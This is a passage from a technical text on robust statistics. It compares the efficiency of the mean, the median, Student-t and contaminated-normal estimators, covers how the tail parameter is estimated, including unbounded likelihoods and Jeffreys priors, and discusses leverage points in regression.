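Both scores average zero under symmetric errors, so this is the squared correlation between them.

For the median under standard normal errors, ψ is the sign of e and g is e. Both have a mean square of 1, and E[ψg] is the mean absolute error, √(2/π), so the efficiency is 2/π, or 64%. The t score with ν = 4 follows g much more closely because it is almost linear near the centre, where most normal errors lie, and bends away only further out.

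### Student-t and Laplace errors

The information matrix in Ng and colleagues gives each observation with t errors an information of (ν + 1)/(ν + 3) about the location, in units of 1/σ². The best possible variance is therefore (ν + 3)/(ν + 1), multiplied by σ²/n. The mean has variance ν/(ν − 2) in the same units, so for ν above 2

efficiency of the mean = (ν − 2)(ν + 3) / (ν(ν + 1)).

When errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the asymptotic efficiency of the sample mean relative to the maximum likelihood estimate is 50% at ν = 3, 80% at ν = 5 and 93% at ν = 9. Hampel obtained the last two figures from formulas that Fisher published in 1922. At ν = 2 and below, the variance is infinite, so the efficiency is zero.

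The median's variance is 1/(4f(0)²), which leads to

efficiency of the median = 4f(0)² (ν + 3)/(ν + 1).

The median's efficiency under Student-t errors changes much less with ν than the mean's. It is 8/π², or 81%, at both ν = 1 and ν = 3, peaks at 83% at ν = 2, and declines slowly to 77% at ν = 5 and 72% at ν = 9. The median is more precise than the mean only when ν is below about 4.7. For careful observers like those Jeffreys studied, whose errors had ν between 5 and 9, replacing the mean with the median would have lost precision, while a t fit with ν = 4 would have gained some.

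Under Laplace errors, the median is the best estimate and the mean is 50% efficient. The t fit is 76% efficient, because its smooth score cannot reproduce the jump in the Laplace score at the centre.

That difference is easy to miss in a small experiment, because going from 50% to 76% efficiency reduces the standard error by only about a fifth. This may be why Martin and Mortlock saw little difference between the coefficients from normal and t models when the scatter followed a Laplace distribution. Their measurements also contained normal noise, which would have blurred the Laplace peak.

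### The price of a fixed ν under normal errors

Fitting a t distribution to normal errors also changes the scale. The t distribution expects more large errors than normal data contain, so the fitted scale σ* settles below the true standard deviation σ. Gagnon and Hayashi show that in a large sample it solves

(ν + 1)[1 − √(2πc) exp(c/2) Φ(−√c)] = 1, where c = ν(σ*/σ)².

They then express the variance of the t-based coefficients as the least-squares variance multiplied by

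E[Z²/(1 + Z²/c)²] / (E[(1 − Z²/c)/(1 + Z²/c)²])²,

where Z is standard normal. Substituting the equation for σ* reduces this to

((ν + 1)/2) × (σ²/σ*² − 1).

For ν = 4, σ* is 0.831σ, and the factor is 2.5 × 0.448, or 1.12. Gagnon and Hayashi describe the increase as around 10%, which is a reasonable reading of their graph.

A similar calculation for true Cauchy errors gives an efficiency of 4ν/(1 + ν)². Together, the two results show how much efficiency a given ν loses under each error distribution.

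| Fixed ν | σ*/σ, normal errors | Variance relative to the mean, normal errors | Efficiency, normal errors | Efficiency, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.29 | 77% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 85% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 89% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 92% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 97% | 33% |

When the errors are normal, setting ν = 1 loses even more precision than using the median. Raising ν from 1 to 3 recovers most of that loss. Raising it from 4 to 10 reduces the variance under normal errors by only another 8% and halves the efficiency under Cauchy errors. A value of 3 to 5 is a sensible default for roughly normal errors with occasional outliers. A smaller value makes more sense for combining results from different laboratories, where Bailey found ν near 2.

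### The contaminated normal

The mixture has no such simple formulas, so its information must be computed by numerical integration. For ε = 0.1, k = 3 and a narrow component with variance 1, the information is 0.796, which makes the best possible variance 1.256. Tukey's calculation gives a variance of 1.80 for both the mean and the median, so each is 70% efficient, in line with Hampel's figure for the mean.

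For the other rows, the fitted scale σ* solves E[zψ(z)] = 1, with z = e/σ*, and the correlation formula then gives the efficiency. Under normal errors, the mixture fit has σ* = 0.90σ and a variance 5% above the sample mean's, about half the increase for the t fit. The increase is smaller because the mixture's score stays close to a straight line over a wider range of errors than the t score does.

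The Gaussian mixture also does well under t errors down to ν = 3, but fails under Cauchy errors. An observation's pull on the estimate has no upper limit, so the estimate has a finite variance only if the errors do, even with a larger k. The 95% and the zero both arise because the model's two components are Gaussian.

These figures are for fixed ε and k. Estimating them can improve precision, since with clean data the estimate of ε can move towards zero or that of k towards 1, but small samples contain little information about either.

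### How much efficiency matters in practice

In a 1979 note that Huber summarises, Tukey wrote that users of robust methods can treat all efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same, while designers should care about another half a per cent. By the standard for users, the t fit with ν = 4 is as good as the best estimate, or within a point of it, in every row except the Cauchy and the Laplace. The mixture meets this standard in the same rows. The median reaches 90% only under Laplace errors.

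The standard makes sense because other uncertainties are usually larger. A 10% loss of efficiency widens an interval by about 5%, which rarely changes a conclusion. A 50% loss widens it by 41%. The analyst may have no warning, because the usual standard error of the mean is correct, though a more efficient estimator would have a smaller one.

Tukey also thought that using a robust method mattered more than which one people chose. He advised routinely running both a classical and a robust analysis, and worrying only when they differed enough to matter.

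### The Princeton study

Andrews, Bickel, Hampel, Huber, Rogers and Tukey tested these questions in finite samples at Princeton in 1970–71, in the first large comparison of location estimators. They published it in 1972 as *Robust Estimates of Location*. Most of them were more interested in regression, but they limited the study to estimating a single centre, a problem they thought they understood.

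They compared some 68 estimators in about 40 situations, each a combination of an error distribution and a sample size. Tukey mainly wanted a compromise estimator that would perform well for errors ranging from normal to very heavy-tailed. Hampel says the study included the arithmetic mean only marginally, as a reference, to show how bad it was.

The differences between good estimators were often smaller than the random variation of the simulations. To reduce this variation, Tukey used "Monte Carlo swindles", which rely on information that the person running the simulation has but a real analyst does not. Suppose each error is Y/Z, with Y standard normal and Z drawn independently, as in a scale mixture of normals. That person knows every Z, so they can calculate the ideal weighted mean, with weights Z², whose variance given the Zs is exactly 1/ΣZ². Any estimator that shifts with the data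 equals this mean plus a remainder, and the two are independent given the Zs. Only the variance of the remainder needs simulating, and it is small for a good estimator.

The published study was the first of a series. A later round in 1972 added rank-based estimates and rules that reject outliers before averaging, both conspicuously missing from the first. Huber heard that the series went on until Tukey ran out of letters for naming the rounds.

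### Samples of 25

In *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Lucas ran a smaller experiment that includes two of the three models. He drew 400 samples of 25 readings from each of several distributions and estimated the centre of each sample in several ways. The table gives the standard deviation of each method's estimates over the 400 samples, so smaller is better.

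| True errors | Mean | Median | Student-t, ν = 5 | Student-t, ν = 1 | Student-t, ν estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.205 | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.259 | 0.209 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.340 | 0.264 | 0.251 | 0.260 | 0.258 |
| Cauchy | 29.1 | 0.317 | 0.383 | 0.280 | 0.289 |
| Contaminated normal | 0.206 | 0.088 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.079 |

In the last row, 90% of errors have a standard deviation of 1/3 and the rest have one of 3, so the wide component is nine times as wide as the narrow one, compared with three times in Tukey's example. With the errors in the last row, the mean would need about 6.5 times as many readings to match the precision of the t fit with ν = 5.

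The large-sample formulas already work well at this sample size. For normal errors they predict 0.200 for the mean, 0.251 for the median, 0.209 for ν = 5 and 0.258 for ν = 1. For Cauchy errors they predict 0.314 for the median, 0.379 for ν = 5 and 0.283 for ν = 1. All of these are within about 3% of Lucas's results, which is roughly the accuracy that 400 samples allow, so smaller gaps in the table, such as those between the t fits in the ν = 3 row, could be due to chance. The 29.1 for the mean under Cauchy errors is not a stable estimate, because the true standard deviation is infinite.

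Lucas also reports that the median's estimated standard error was badly wrong, at 0.034 instead of 0.088 for the contaminated normal and 0.601 instead of 0.317 for the Cauchy. This is weak evidence against the median, because the error looks like the result of an extra factor in the calculation. Across the symmetric distributions, the reported value is off by a factor close to the estimated scale. The standard errors for the t fits with fixed ν were close to the true spread.

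Lucas's experiment draws errors from a contaminated normal but includes no estimator based on that mixture's likelihood. The results therefore cannot show whether such an estimator would have outperformed the t model on errors from the mixture.

### Mixtures and Student-t models on the same data

Hamura and colleagues compared a t model with a mixture whose main component is normal and whose second component is a t distribution with ν = 1/2 rather than another Gaussian. They simulated 500 data sets of 300 observations with 20 predictors. The errors were normal, but in some settings 5% or 10% of them came from a normal distribution shifted by 5 or 10 standard deviations in one direction. The table gives the root mean squared error of the coefficients, multiplied by 100.

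| Outliers | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 | Cauchy | Normal plus t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.32 | 6.78 | 7.84 | 6.32 |
| 5%, shifted by 5 | 10.67 | 7.13 | 7.95 | 6.82 |
| 10%, shifted by 5 | 15.85 | 8.33 | 8.35 | 9.59 |
| 5%, shifted by 10 | 18.82 | 6.88 | 7.83 | 6.57 |
| 10%, shifted by 10 | 29.68 | 7.43 | 8.04 | 7.68 |

Without outliers, the mixture lost no measurable precision. Squaring the ratios of errors gives efficiencies of 87% for the t model with ν = 3 and 65% for the Cauchy, a little above the theoretical 85% and 60%. With 5% outliers the mixture was still more precise, but with 10% that t model did better, most clearly when the outliers were close to the good data and harder to classify.

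Gagnon and colleagues fitted the mixture of two normals that Box and Tiao had proposed, along with t models with ν from 1 to 10. They followed Anscombe and Guttman in describing each method by a premium and a protection. The premium is the percentage by which the method's error exceeds the normal model's on clean data, and the protection is the percentage by which it falls below the normal model's on contaminated data. The errors are root mean squares, so a 12% increase in variance is a premium of only about 6%. They simulated 250,000 data sets of 50 or 100 observations, some with 5% or 10% of the errors centred seven standard deviations from zero. For the coefficients, the mixture gave the best balance of premium and protection, though often by a small margin. For σ, a model with log-Pareto tails did better than the mixture.

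Neither study fitted a Laplace model, but *Robust Modeling of Differential Gene Expression Data Using Normal/Independent Distributions* (2015) fitted all three. It simulated gene measurements with t errors at ν = 2 and tried to detect the genes whose level differed between two groups. It scored each error model by the area under a curve of true against false detections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the smaller of two differences, the normal model scored 0.835, the contaminated normal 0.841 and the Laplace 0.883. For the larger, they scored 0.955, 0.965 and 0.967, and the Student-t was the best of the models tested. The order broadly agrees with the efficiencies, since the contaminated normal is the weakest of the three heavy-tailed models when the tails are very heavy. But the scores cannot be converted into efficiencies, because they measure how well a model detects a difference,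 not how precisely it estimates a centre.

### Claimed precision

An efficient estimate can still have a misleading interval. In a large sample, the width of a Bayesian interval depends on the curvature of the log likelihood, which is nE[ψ′(z)]/σ*². If the errors are normal, integration by parts turns the scale condition E[zψ(z)] = 1 into E[ψ′(z)] = σ*²/σ². The curvature is then n/σ², the same as under the normal model.

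With normal errors, the standard error calculated from each of the three replacement models matches that of the mean, but the true standard error is larger, by 3% for the mixture, 6% for the t with ν = 4 and 25% for the median. A nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true value about 94% of the time under that t model and 88% under the Laplace. The same calculation gives 93% for ν = 3 and 87% for the Cauchy, and Hamura and colleagues found 93.2% and 88.6% in their simulations without outliers. An analyst who wants the median for its robustness should therefore calculate its standard error from an estimate of f(0), not from the Laplace likelihood.

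### Regression with many coefficients

All the large-sample figures assume many more observations than coefficients. Ng and colleagues simulated regressions with 210 observations and t errors at ν = 2. With 40 or 80 coefficients, fixing ν at 3 or 4 in the fitted model gave the smallest errors, but with 120 the best value was 7. A fit with that many coefficients can absorb extreme errors, so the residuals have lighter tails than the errors and a small ν discards too much information.

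They also simulated contaminated samples with 100 observations, three coefficients and normal errors, replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the errors with draws from a normal distribution three times as wide, as in Tukey's example. Here the best fixed ν moved in the opposite direction, falling as the share of replaced errors grew.

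## Whether the tail shape should be estimated from the data

The best fixed ν in Ng and colleagues' larger simulations ranged from 3 to 7, depending on the number of coefficients. An analyst with one data set cannot run that comparison, because it requires knowing the true coefficients. The analyst can instead estimate the tail shape along with the centre and scale, using ν for a Student-t model or ε and k for a contaminated normal. The Laplace distribution has no tail parameter, so choosing it fixes the tail shape.

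Estimating the tail shape makes the amount of discounting depend on the sample. McLachlan, Ng and Bean (2006), in *Robust Cluster Analysis via Mixture Models*, consider this an attractive feature of the t model. In one of their examples, 600 points form three normal groups and 20 noise points lie scattered around the edges. They fitted a t distribution with its own ν to each group and obtained estimates of 190, 3.4 and 2.6. The first of these distributions is practically normal, while the other two have heavy tails, presumably because their groups absorbed the noise.

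Estimating ν also does not increase the large-sample variance of the estimate of the location μ, because when the errors are symmetric, the information about μ is separate from the information about σ and ν. Estimating ν therefore gives full large-sample efficiency under any t distribution, whereas fixing ν = 4 gives 89% efficiency under normal errors. The reasons to fix ν are small samples and outliers that did not come from a t distribution.

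### How precisely a sample determines ν

The information matrix in Ng and colleagues gives the large-sample standard error of ν. Reducing that error to 1 takes about 26 observations if the true ν is 2, 100 if it is 3, 270 if it is 4 and 8,100 if it is 10. These sample sizes are somewhat too low. With 300 observations, one coefficient and a true ν of 2, the formula gives a standard error of 0.29, while the typical error in Ng and colleagues' simulations was 0.35.

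A large ν is hard to estimate because t distributions with ν = 10 and ν = 30 differ mainly in the far tails, where a sample has few observations. For the same reason, confusing the two does little harm to the location estimate.

Lucas's *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator* uses samples of 25 readings to show how widely estimates of ν can vary. The search for ν had an upper limit of about 695.

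| True errors | Median estimate of ν | Mean estimate of ν |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 695 | 499 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 3.8 | 169 |
| Cauchy | 1.1 | 11 |
| Contaminated normal | 1.7 | 79 |

The medians are sensible, but the means are far higher because some samples from every distribution looked normal and produced huge estimates. In the last row's distribution, 90% of the errors come from a single normal component, yet the typical estimate is between 1 and 2.

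A single reading can have the same effect. For the six introductory readings, the likelihood has a peak at a ν of about 0.8, where the t distribution has no mean. Without the 15.0, the estimate of ν would be infinite, because the other five readings have lighter tails than a normal sample. The estimate of μ is 10.00 in both cases.

### Lucas's theorems

Lucas explained this contrast by deriving the influence functions of all three estimates. Each is a combination of the derivatives of the log density with respect to μ, σ and ν. For a distant reading, the derivatives for μ and σ stay bounded, but the one for ν behaves like

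−log |z| + constant.

A distant reading is much more probable under a smaller ν than under a larger one, and the ratio keeps growing with distance. The influence function of ν therefore has no lower bound. The influence function of σ has no lower bound either, because the information matrix links σ to ν. Since the error distribution is symmetric, the matrix does not link μ to ν or σ, so the influence function of μ stays bounded and still returns to zero as the reading moves farther away.

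The table gives the influence functions for a true ν of 4 and σ = 1, calculated from Ng and colleagues' information matrix. Multiplying an entry by a small share of contamination gives the approximate change in the estimate.

| Distance of the contamination | Influence on μ | Influence on σ, ν fixed | Influence on σ, ν estimated | Influence on ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.3 | −8 | −226 |
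| 100 | 0.07 | 3.5 | −39 | −843 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 3.5 | −70 | −1,475 |

When ν is estimated, if one reading in 10,000 lies 100 units away, ν falls by about 0.08 and σ by about 0.004. σ falls because a t distribution with heavier tails needs a smaller scale to fit the same central readings. If ν were fixed, the outlier would raise σ instead.

A bounded influence on μ does not guarantee a reliable standard error, so Lucas also studied the change-of-variance function, which measures how a little contamination changes the variance of an estimate. When ν is estimated, this function is generally unbounded for μ, but it is bounded if the errors follow a t distribution. This is because, with t errors, the true σ and ν minimise the variance of the location estimate, so small errors in them have no first-order effect on that variance. Under other error distributions, the fitted ν need not minimise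 the variance, and a shift in ν can change it directly.

Lucas proved that the method is not robust in this sense, but argued that this matters little in practice because the influence functions diverge at a "very slow" rate. Each tenfold increase in an observation's distance adds the same amount to its influence. The simulations mostly support this argument for location. Under the contaminated normal, the estimates of μ had a standard deviation of 0.079 and an average reported standard error of 0.076. Under normal errors, the figures were 0.209 and 0.189, so the reported standard error was about 10% too small, compared with 4% for ν fixed at 5.

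The reply does not extend to the estimate of ν itself. One bad reading can change the answer to whether the errors have a finite variance, for example. Lucas considered estimators based on kurtosis, the mean absolute error or the most extreme readings, and found that none of them solves the problem. Limiting the effect of outliers biases the estimate of ν upwards, and a correction that removes the bias for one t distribution generally fails for the others.

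Lucas also tried choosing the ν that gave the smallest estimated standard error for μ. This overstated the precision under every distribution tested. For normal samples, the average reported standard error was 0.176, while the true spread was 0.241.

### Likelihoods without a maximum

Estimating the tail shape can also make the likelihood infinite, as Fernández and Steel warned. If a t fit passes exactly through s of n points, each of those points contributes a factor of 1/σ, and the likelihood grows without limit as σ approaches 0 when ν < s/(n − s). For a single location and a sample without ties, s is 1 and this threshold is only 1/(n − 1), but rounding can create ties that raise it. If three of six readings are recorded as 10.0, the likelihood is unbounded for every ν below 1.

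Azzalini and Genton nevertheless regard these spikes as a minor problem. In one case they cite, the theoretical limit was 8/13, but the only spike appeared at ν = 0.06, and the ordinary maximum was at 1.14. Far in the tail of a t distribution with ν = 0.06, an error is only about 13% less likely to exceed ten times a given size than to exceed that size. Nobody would propose such a model for measurement errors, so excluding very small values of ν loses nothing.

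That is less reassuring in a regression with many coefficients. Ng and colleagues simulated 300 observations with a true ν of 2 and estimated ν in several ways. The table compares two of these, ordinary maximum likelihood and an adjusted version. It also gives p/(n − p), the value of ν below which the likelihood is unbounded with n observations and p coefficients.

| Coefficients | Typical error in ν, maximum likelihood | Typical error in ν, adjusted likelihood | Unbounded below ν = |
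|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 1.45 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 1.68 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

With 80 coefficients, the maximum likelihood estimates of the tail shape were below 1. Their typical error of 1.68 implies values near 0.3, where the likelihood has no maximum, so the optimiser had probably reached the spike.

The adjusted version subtracts half the log determinant of the information matrix for the coefficients and σ. Near a spike, the information about each coefficient grows like 1/σ², so the adjustment multiplies the likelihood by about σ^p. This cancels the σ^(−p) from the p exactly fitted points, which probably explains much of the improvement. However, the method can greatly overestimate ν in small samples. With 100 observations and 40 coefficients, its estimate of ν exceeded 10 in 26% of the runs that finished,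 although the true value was 2.

#### A core that collapses onto one reading

A contaminated normal with k fixed has a bounded likelihood as long as the readings are not all equal. If k is free, a single reading is enough to make it infinite. Put the centre exactly on one reading, hold the width of the wide component at τ = kσ, and let σ shrink. The likelihood is then at least

(1 − ε)/(σ√(2π)) × Π (ε/τ)φ(rᵢ/τ),

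where the product runs over the other readings and rᵢ is the distance of each from the centre. The product does not depend on σ, while the factor in front grows like 1/σ. This happens for any ε between 0 and 1.

For the six readings, a core centred on 10.0 has a higher likelihood than the sensible solution only when σ is below about 0.000008 and k is above about 270,000. An upper limit on k of 100, or even 1,000, rules out that fit without affecting any plausible one. The wide component then has to shrink with the core, and as σ approaches zero, the density of every other reading falls to zero faster than 1/σ grows. Mixtures for several variables need more care. McLachlan and colleagues warn that with many variables and few observations, the estimated scale matrices can become nearly singular, for t components as well as normal ones.

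### Priors on ν

A Bayesian analysis may not need to exclude a spike, because it averages over the coefficients instead of maximising. The spike at a fit through p points is only about σ wide in each of p directions, so its volume shrinks like σ^p, which offsets its height. Whether the integral stays finite depends on the prior.

As ν goes to infinity, the likelihood levels off at its value under normal errors. A flat prior on ν from zero to infinity therefore gives a posterior that integrates to infinity, so it is improper. A prior that integrates to one avoids this, but it largely determines the posterior for ν where the likelihood is nearly flat. Fonseca, Ferreira and Migon (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis for the Student-t regression model*, described this problem and proposed two priors based on Harold Jeffreys's rule, which derives the prior from the information matrix.

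Fonseca and colleagues stated that both priors led to proper posteriors, but Vallejos and Steel (2013), in *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors*, showed that the full Jeffreys prior does not. It includes an extra factor of σ^(−p), which cancels the shrinking volume of the spike. The posterior can then be proper only if the prior excludes every ν up to p/(n − p), the same limit as for the likelihood. Two earlier studies had found that intervals for ν based on this prior had very poor coverage with 30 observations, and Vallejos and Steel suggest the improper posterior as a possible cause. Fonseca and colleagues published a correction in 2014.

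Vallejos and Steel recommend the other proposal, the independence Jeffreys prior, which treats the coefficients separately:

π(ν) ∝ √(ν/(ν + 3)) × √(Ψ′(ν/2) − Ψ′((ν + 1)/2) − 2(ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 1)²)),

where Ψ′ is the second derivative of the log gamma function. It gives a proper posterior when there are more observations than coefficients. Numerical integration shows that it puts about 60% of its probability on ν below 1 and only about 7% above 10. "Objective" here means that a formal rule produced the prior, and an analyst with a small sample who expects the errors to have a mean should probably use a different one. He, Sun and He (2021), in *Objective Bayesian Analysis for the Student-t Linear Regression*, derived a further set of formal priors and checked that each gives a proper posterior.

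These guarantees assume that a fit passes through no more than p points. Rounded data can break that assumption, and Fernández and Steel found that rounding can prevent a Bayesian analysis altogether. They avoid this by treating each recorded value as a small interval, so 10.1 stands for anything from 10.05 to 10.15. The likelihood then uses probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, instead of densities.

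### The boundary at infinite ν

The normal distribution lies at the edge of the t family, and this causes a different kind of difficulty. Let γ = 1/ν, so that γ = 0 is the normal. For small γ, the log density is the normal one plus

γ(z⁴/4 − z²/2 − 1/4).

With μ and σ taken from the normal fit, the log likelihood of a sample has slope n(κ − 3)/4 at γ = 0, where κ is the sample kurtosis. If κ is below 3, the likelihood falls as γ increases from zero, and the estimate of ν is usually infinite. This happens in about half of large normal samples. The usual standard errors and tests for ν fail when the errors are normal because they assume that the true parameter value is not at the edge of its range.

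Azzalini and Genton encountered this problem with a skewed t distribution. With 100 observations and a true ν of 10, about a third of their fits gave extreme estimates, mostly of ν, and the interquartile range of the estimates of ν was about 12,000. They replaced the extreme estimates with the smallest values that a likelihood-ratio test did not reject. With a lenient version of the test, the interquartile range fell to 16.

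The same slope explains a failure that Ng and colleagues found. They simulated 300 observations with 80 coefficients and replaced a share of the responses with 5 or −5, in equal numbers. With 10% of the responses replaced, estimating ν by adjusted likelihood beat least squares. With 30% replaced, all the methods that estimated ν did about as badly as least squares. The kurtosis of the errors is 5.6 with 10% replaced but only 2.8 with 30%, slightly below the normal distribution's 3. So many errors lie at the same distance that the distribution no longer looks heavy-tailed, and the model with estimated ν stops discounting them, which a model with a small fixed ν does not do.

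### Hjort's tolerance bound

When the errors are close to normal, estimating ν may increase variance more than it reduces bias. Hjort (2026), in *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate*, calculated the point at which the two effects balance. The paper appeared online in March 2026 but seems to date from about 1993, because its latest references are from that year and a companion paper on the general theory, Hjort (2026), is dated 1 May 1993.

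Hjort compared the normal model with the t model with μ, σ and ν all estimated, in the case where the errors truly follow a t distribution. To keep the comparison close, he let ν grow in proportion to √n. If ν stayed the same, the normal model's bias would dominate in large samples and it would always lose. The distance from normality, measured in standard errors of γ, is

a = √(1.5n)/ν.

For a quantity such as a quantile, the standard deviation or the probability of a large error, the two models share one part of the mean squared error. The remaining part is proportional to

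- a² for the normal model, because of its bias
- Φ(a) − aφ(a) + a²(1 − Φ(a)) for the t model, because of the noise in ν.

At a = 0, these are 0 and 0.5. They are equal at a = 0.84, so the normal model is more precise whenever

ν ≥ 1.458√n.

This limit is about 15 for 100 readings and 29 for 400. It is the same for every such quantity because the two expressions share a factor that cancels when they are compared.

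The bound does not apply to location, where the two models agree to first order near normality. With 100 readings and ν at the limit, the mean is still about 97% efficient, and its efficiency loss shrinks in proportion to 1/ν².

The limit is hard to use as a rule because nobody knows the true ν. At the limit, a 5% test designed to detect t errors detects them only 21% of the time. Wrongly assuming normal errors can also do more harm than estimating ν unnecessarily. For the average absolute error with 100 readings, Hjort's formula implies that the t model's mean squared error is at most about 4% higher than the normal model's when the errors are normal. If ν is 5, the normal model's is roughly 40% higher than the t model's, although the approximation is crude that far from normality. Unless there is good reason to expect nearly normal errors, estimating ν is the safer choice for these quantities.

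Hjort also proposed averaging the two estimates, with a weight that depends on the estimated γ. One version has an extra error of 0.34 under normality, compared with 0.5 for the t model, but its largest extra error over all values of a is 1.15, against about 1 for the t model.

### Recovering ε and k

The contaminated normal also has a boundary problem, which is worse because it involves two parameters. The density does not depend on k when ε is 0, or on ε when k is 1. Near normality, different pairs of ε and k can also look much alike. For example, errors have a kurtosis of 4.6 both when ε = 0.01 and k = 3 and when ε = 0.1 and k = 2.06.

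Even away from the boundary, small samples contain few wide errors. With ε = 0.1, a sample of 25 has 2.5 wide errors on average, and 7% of samples that size have none. The table gives large-sample standard errors for a true ε of 0.1, calculated from the information matrix of the model with σ, ε and k all unknown. For k, it instead gives the factor by which the estimate is typically too high or too low.

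| Readings | Error in ε, k = 3 | Factor for k, k = 3 | Error in ε, k = 10 | Factor for k, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The entries for 25 readings are only a rough guide, because ε cannot be negative. With k = 3, the error in ε is almost as large as ε itself even with 100 readings. If someone labelled every reading as narrow or wide, the error would be only 0.03, so most of the uncertainty comes from the overlap between the two components.

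Recovery is much easier when the bad readings are far from the rest. In Novi Inverardi and Taufer's test, which had such readings, their rule estimated the share of bad readings to within about half a percentage point. But their method used a flat background, so there was no k to estimate.

As with ν, this uncertainty has little effect on the location estimate because the errors are symmetric, but it does affect the outlier probabilities, which are one of the main reasons for choosing a mixture. With 100 readings and k = 3, the range of one standard error either side of the estimated ε runs from 0.02 to 0.18. Across that range, the probability that a reading three units from the centre is faulty rises from 0.27 to 0.80.

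## Outlying predictors and skewed errors

Regression data can contain extreme or wrong predictor values as well as bad responses, and real errors are often skewed. A symmetric heavy-tailed error distribution does not solve either problem by itself.

### The extra force of an extreme predictor

In a regression, the maximum likelihood coefficients solve

Σ xᵢψ(zᵢ) = 0,

with one such equation for each predictor. An observation's influence on a slope is therefore its pull multiplied by its predictor value. The error model controls only the pull. An observation with an extreme predictor value is called a leverage point.

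Suppose five observations lie exactly on the line y = x, at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table gives the fitted slope after adding a sixth observation, with σ known to be 0.1. The contaminated normal has ε = 0.1 and k = 10, and the Student-t has ν = 4.

| Error model | Sixth point at (4, 0) | At (4, −1000) | At (20, 0) | At (1000, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | −124.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Contaminated normal | 1.0 | −124.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
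| Laplace | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Student-t | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The Gaussian mixture is robust to a moderately outlying response at an ordinary predictor value, but not to an extreme one, because its tails are Gaussian. At x = 20, it fails even when the response is 0.

The Laplace fit withstands any response at x = 4, however extreme, but it also fails at x = 20. If the line turns around the point at x = 2, each unit of change in the slope moves it 18 units closer to the sixth point and adds only 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6 to its total distance from the other five. Turning the line therefore reduces the sum of absolute residuals until the line passes through the sixth point. The five good points can prevent this only if the sixth lies below x = 8.

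Residuals do not reliably reveal this kind of error. The point at (20, 0) has a residual of zero in the Laplace fit. In the least-squares fit its residual is −0.6, which is smaller in magnitude than the residuals of four of the five good points.

Giloni, Simonoff and Sengupta (2005), in *Robust Weighted LAD Regression*, show the same effect in measurements of the temperature and brightness of 47 stars. Four red giants, unlike the rest, are cool but very bright. The least absolute deviations line tilts towards them and passes through one of them. It describes the other 43 stars badly, although it has not broken down by the usual definition, since breakdown would take five bad stars.

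### Extreme responses and extreme predictors under Student-t errors

The Student-t fit resists the outlier at x = 20 because the pull of a distant point falls like 1/|z|. When the sixth point has response 0, its distance from the line y = x grows in proportion to x, so the decrease in pull cancels the increase in x. The point's influence on the slope therefore levels off at about (ν + 1)σ, or 0.5, rather than falling to zero.

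The fit eventually fails because a nearly flat line becomes more probable than y = x. Under y = x, the sixth point's residual grows with its x value, which reduces the log-likelihood by an amount that grows like log x. The nearly flat line, at a height of 2, passes through the sixth point and misses four of the others by one or two units, which reduces the log-likelihood by an amount that hardly depends on the sixth point's x value. With these settings, the flat line has the higher likelihood once that value exceeds about 530.

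If the response instead moves away while x stays at 20, any line that followed it would have to miss almost all the good points by ever larger distances, so the t fit gives that response little weight. Hayashi (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model*, explains the difference in terms of conflict. An extreme response contradicts the line through the other observations, but a point far out in the predictor direction need not contradict anything, because some line passes reasonably close to all the data, including that point.

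Hayashi gives sufficient conditions for a t model with unknown scale to partially reject one extreme response. One of them concerns the observation's leverage, which for a single predictor is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

When the response at a point with leverage h changes by one unit, its least-squares residual changes by only 1 − h. Hayashi requires h to be below one half and, with k predictors and an intercept, ν to be below n − k − 2. With 20 observations and one predictor, ν must be below 17. In the example, the sixth point has a leverage of 0.375 at x = 4 and 0.97 at x = 20. The t fit withstands a bad response even at x = 20, but only because the example treats σ as known.

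Peña Gil, Zamar and Yan (2009), in *Bayesian Likelihood Robustness in Linear Models*, formally define robustness to contaminated data and prove that no heavy-tailed error distribution can provide it in linear regression when predictors may be outlying. Theorems about outliers often avoid this problem by letting only the response become extreme. Arashi's theorem does this and also assumes well-behaved predictors.

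That assumption is reasonable in a planned experiment, where the researcher sets the predictors. *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models* (Mizera and Müller, 1999) studies this case with a known scale and shows that the breakdown point depends on how fast the loss grows. Losses that grow logarithmically, such as the Cauchy's, reach the highest breakdown point possible for any estimator that moves along with the data. In a straight-line fit, least absolute deviations can withstand bad values in at most about a quarter of the responses, and only when the design spreads the leverage well. Evenly spaced predictors achieve this, but in the example with a predictor at 20, one bad response there is enough to break the fit. If the predictors can also be wrong, one bad observation can move the fit arbitrarily far under least absolute deviations or the Huber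 loss, just as it can under least squares.

### Limiting the effect of the predictors

One remedy is to give each observation a second weight that depends on its predictors. Giloni and colleagues do this for least absolute deviations. They take the 60% of observations closest to the median of each predictor, compute every observation's leverage relative to that group, and make the weight inversely proportional to the square root of the leverage.

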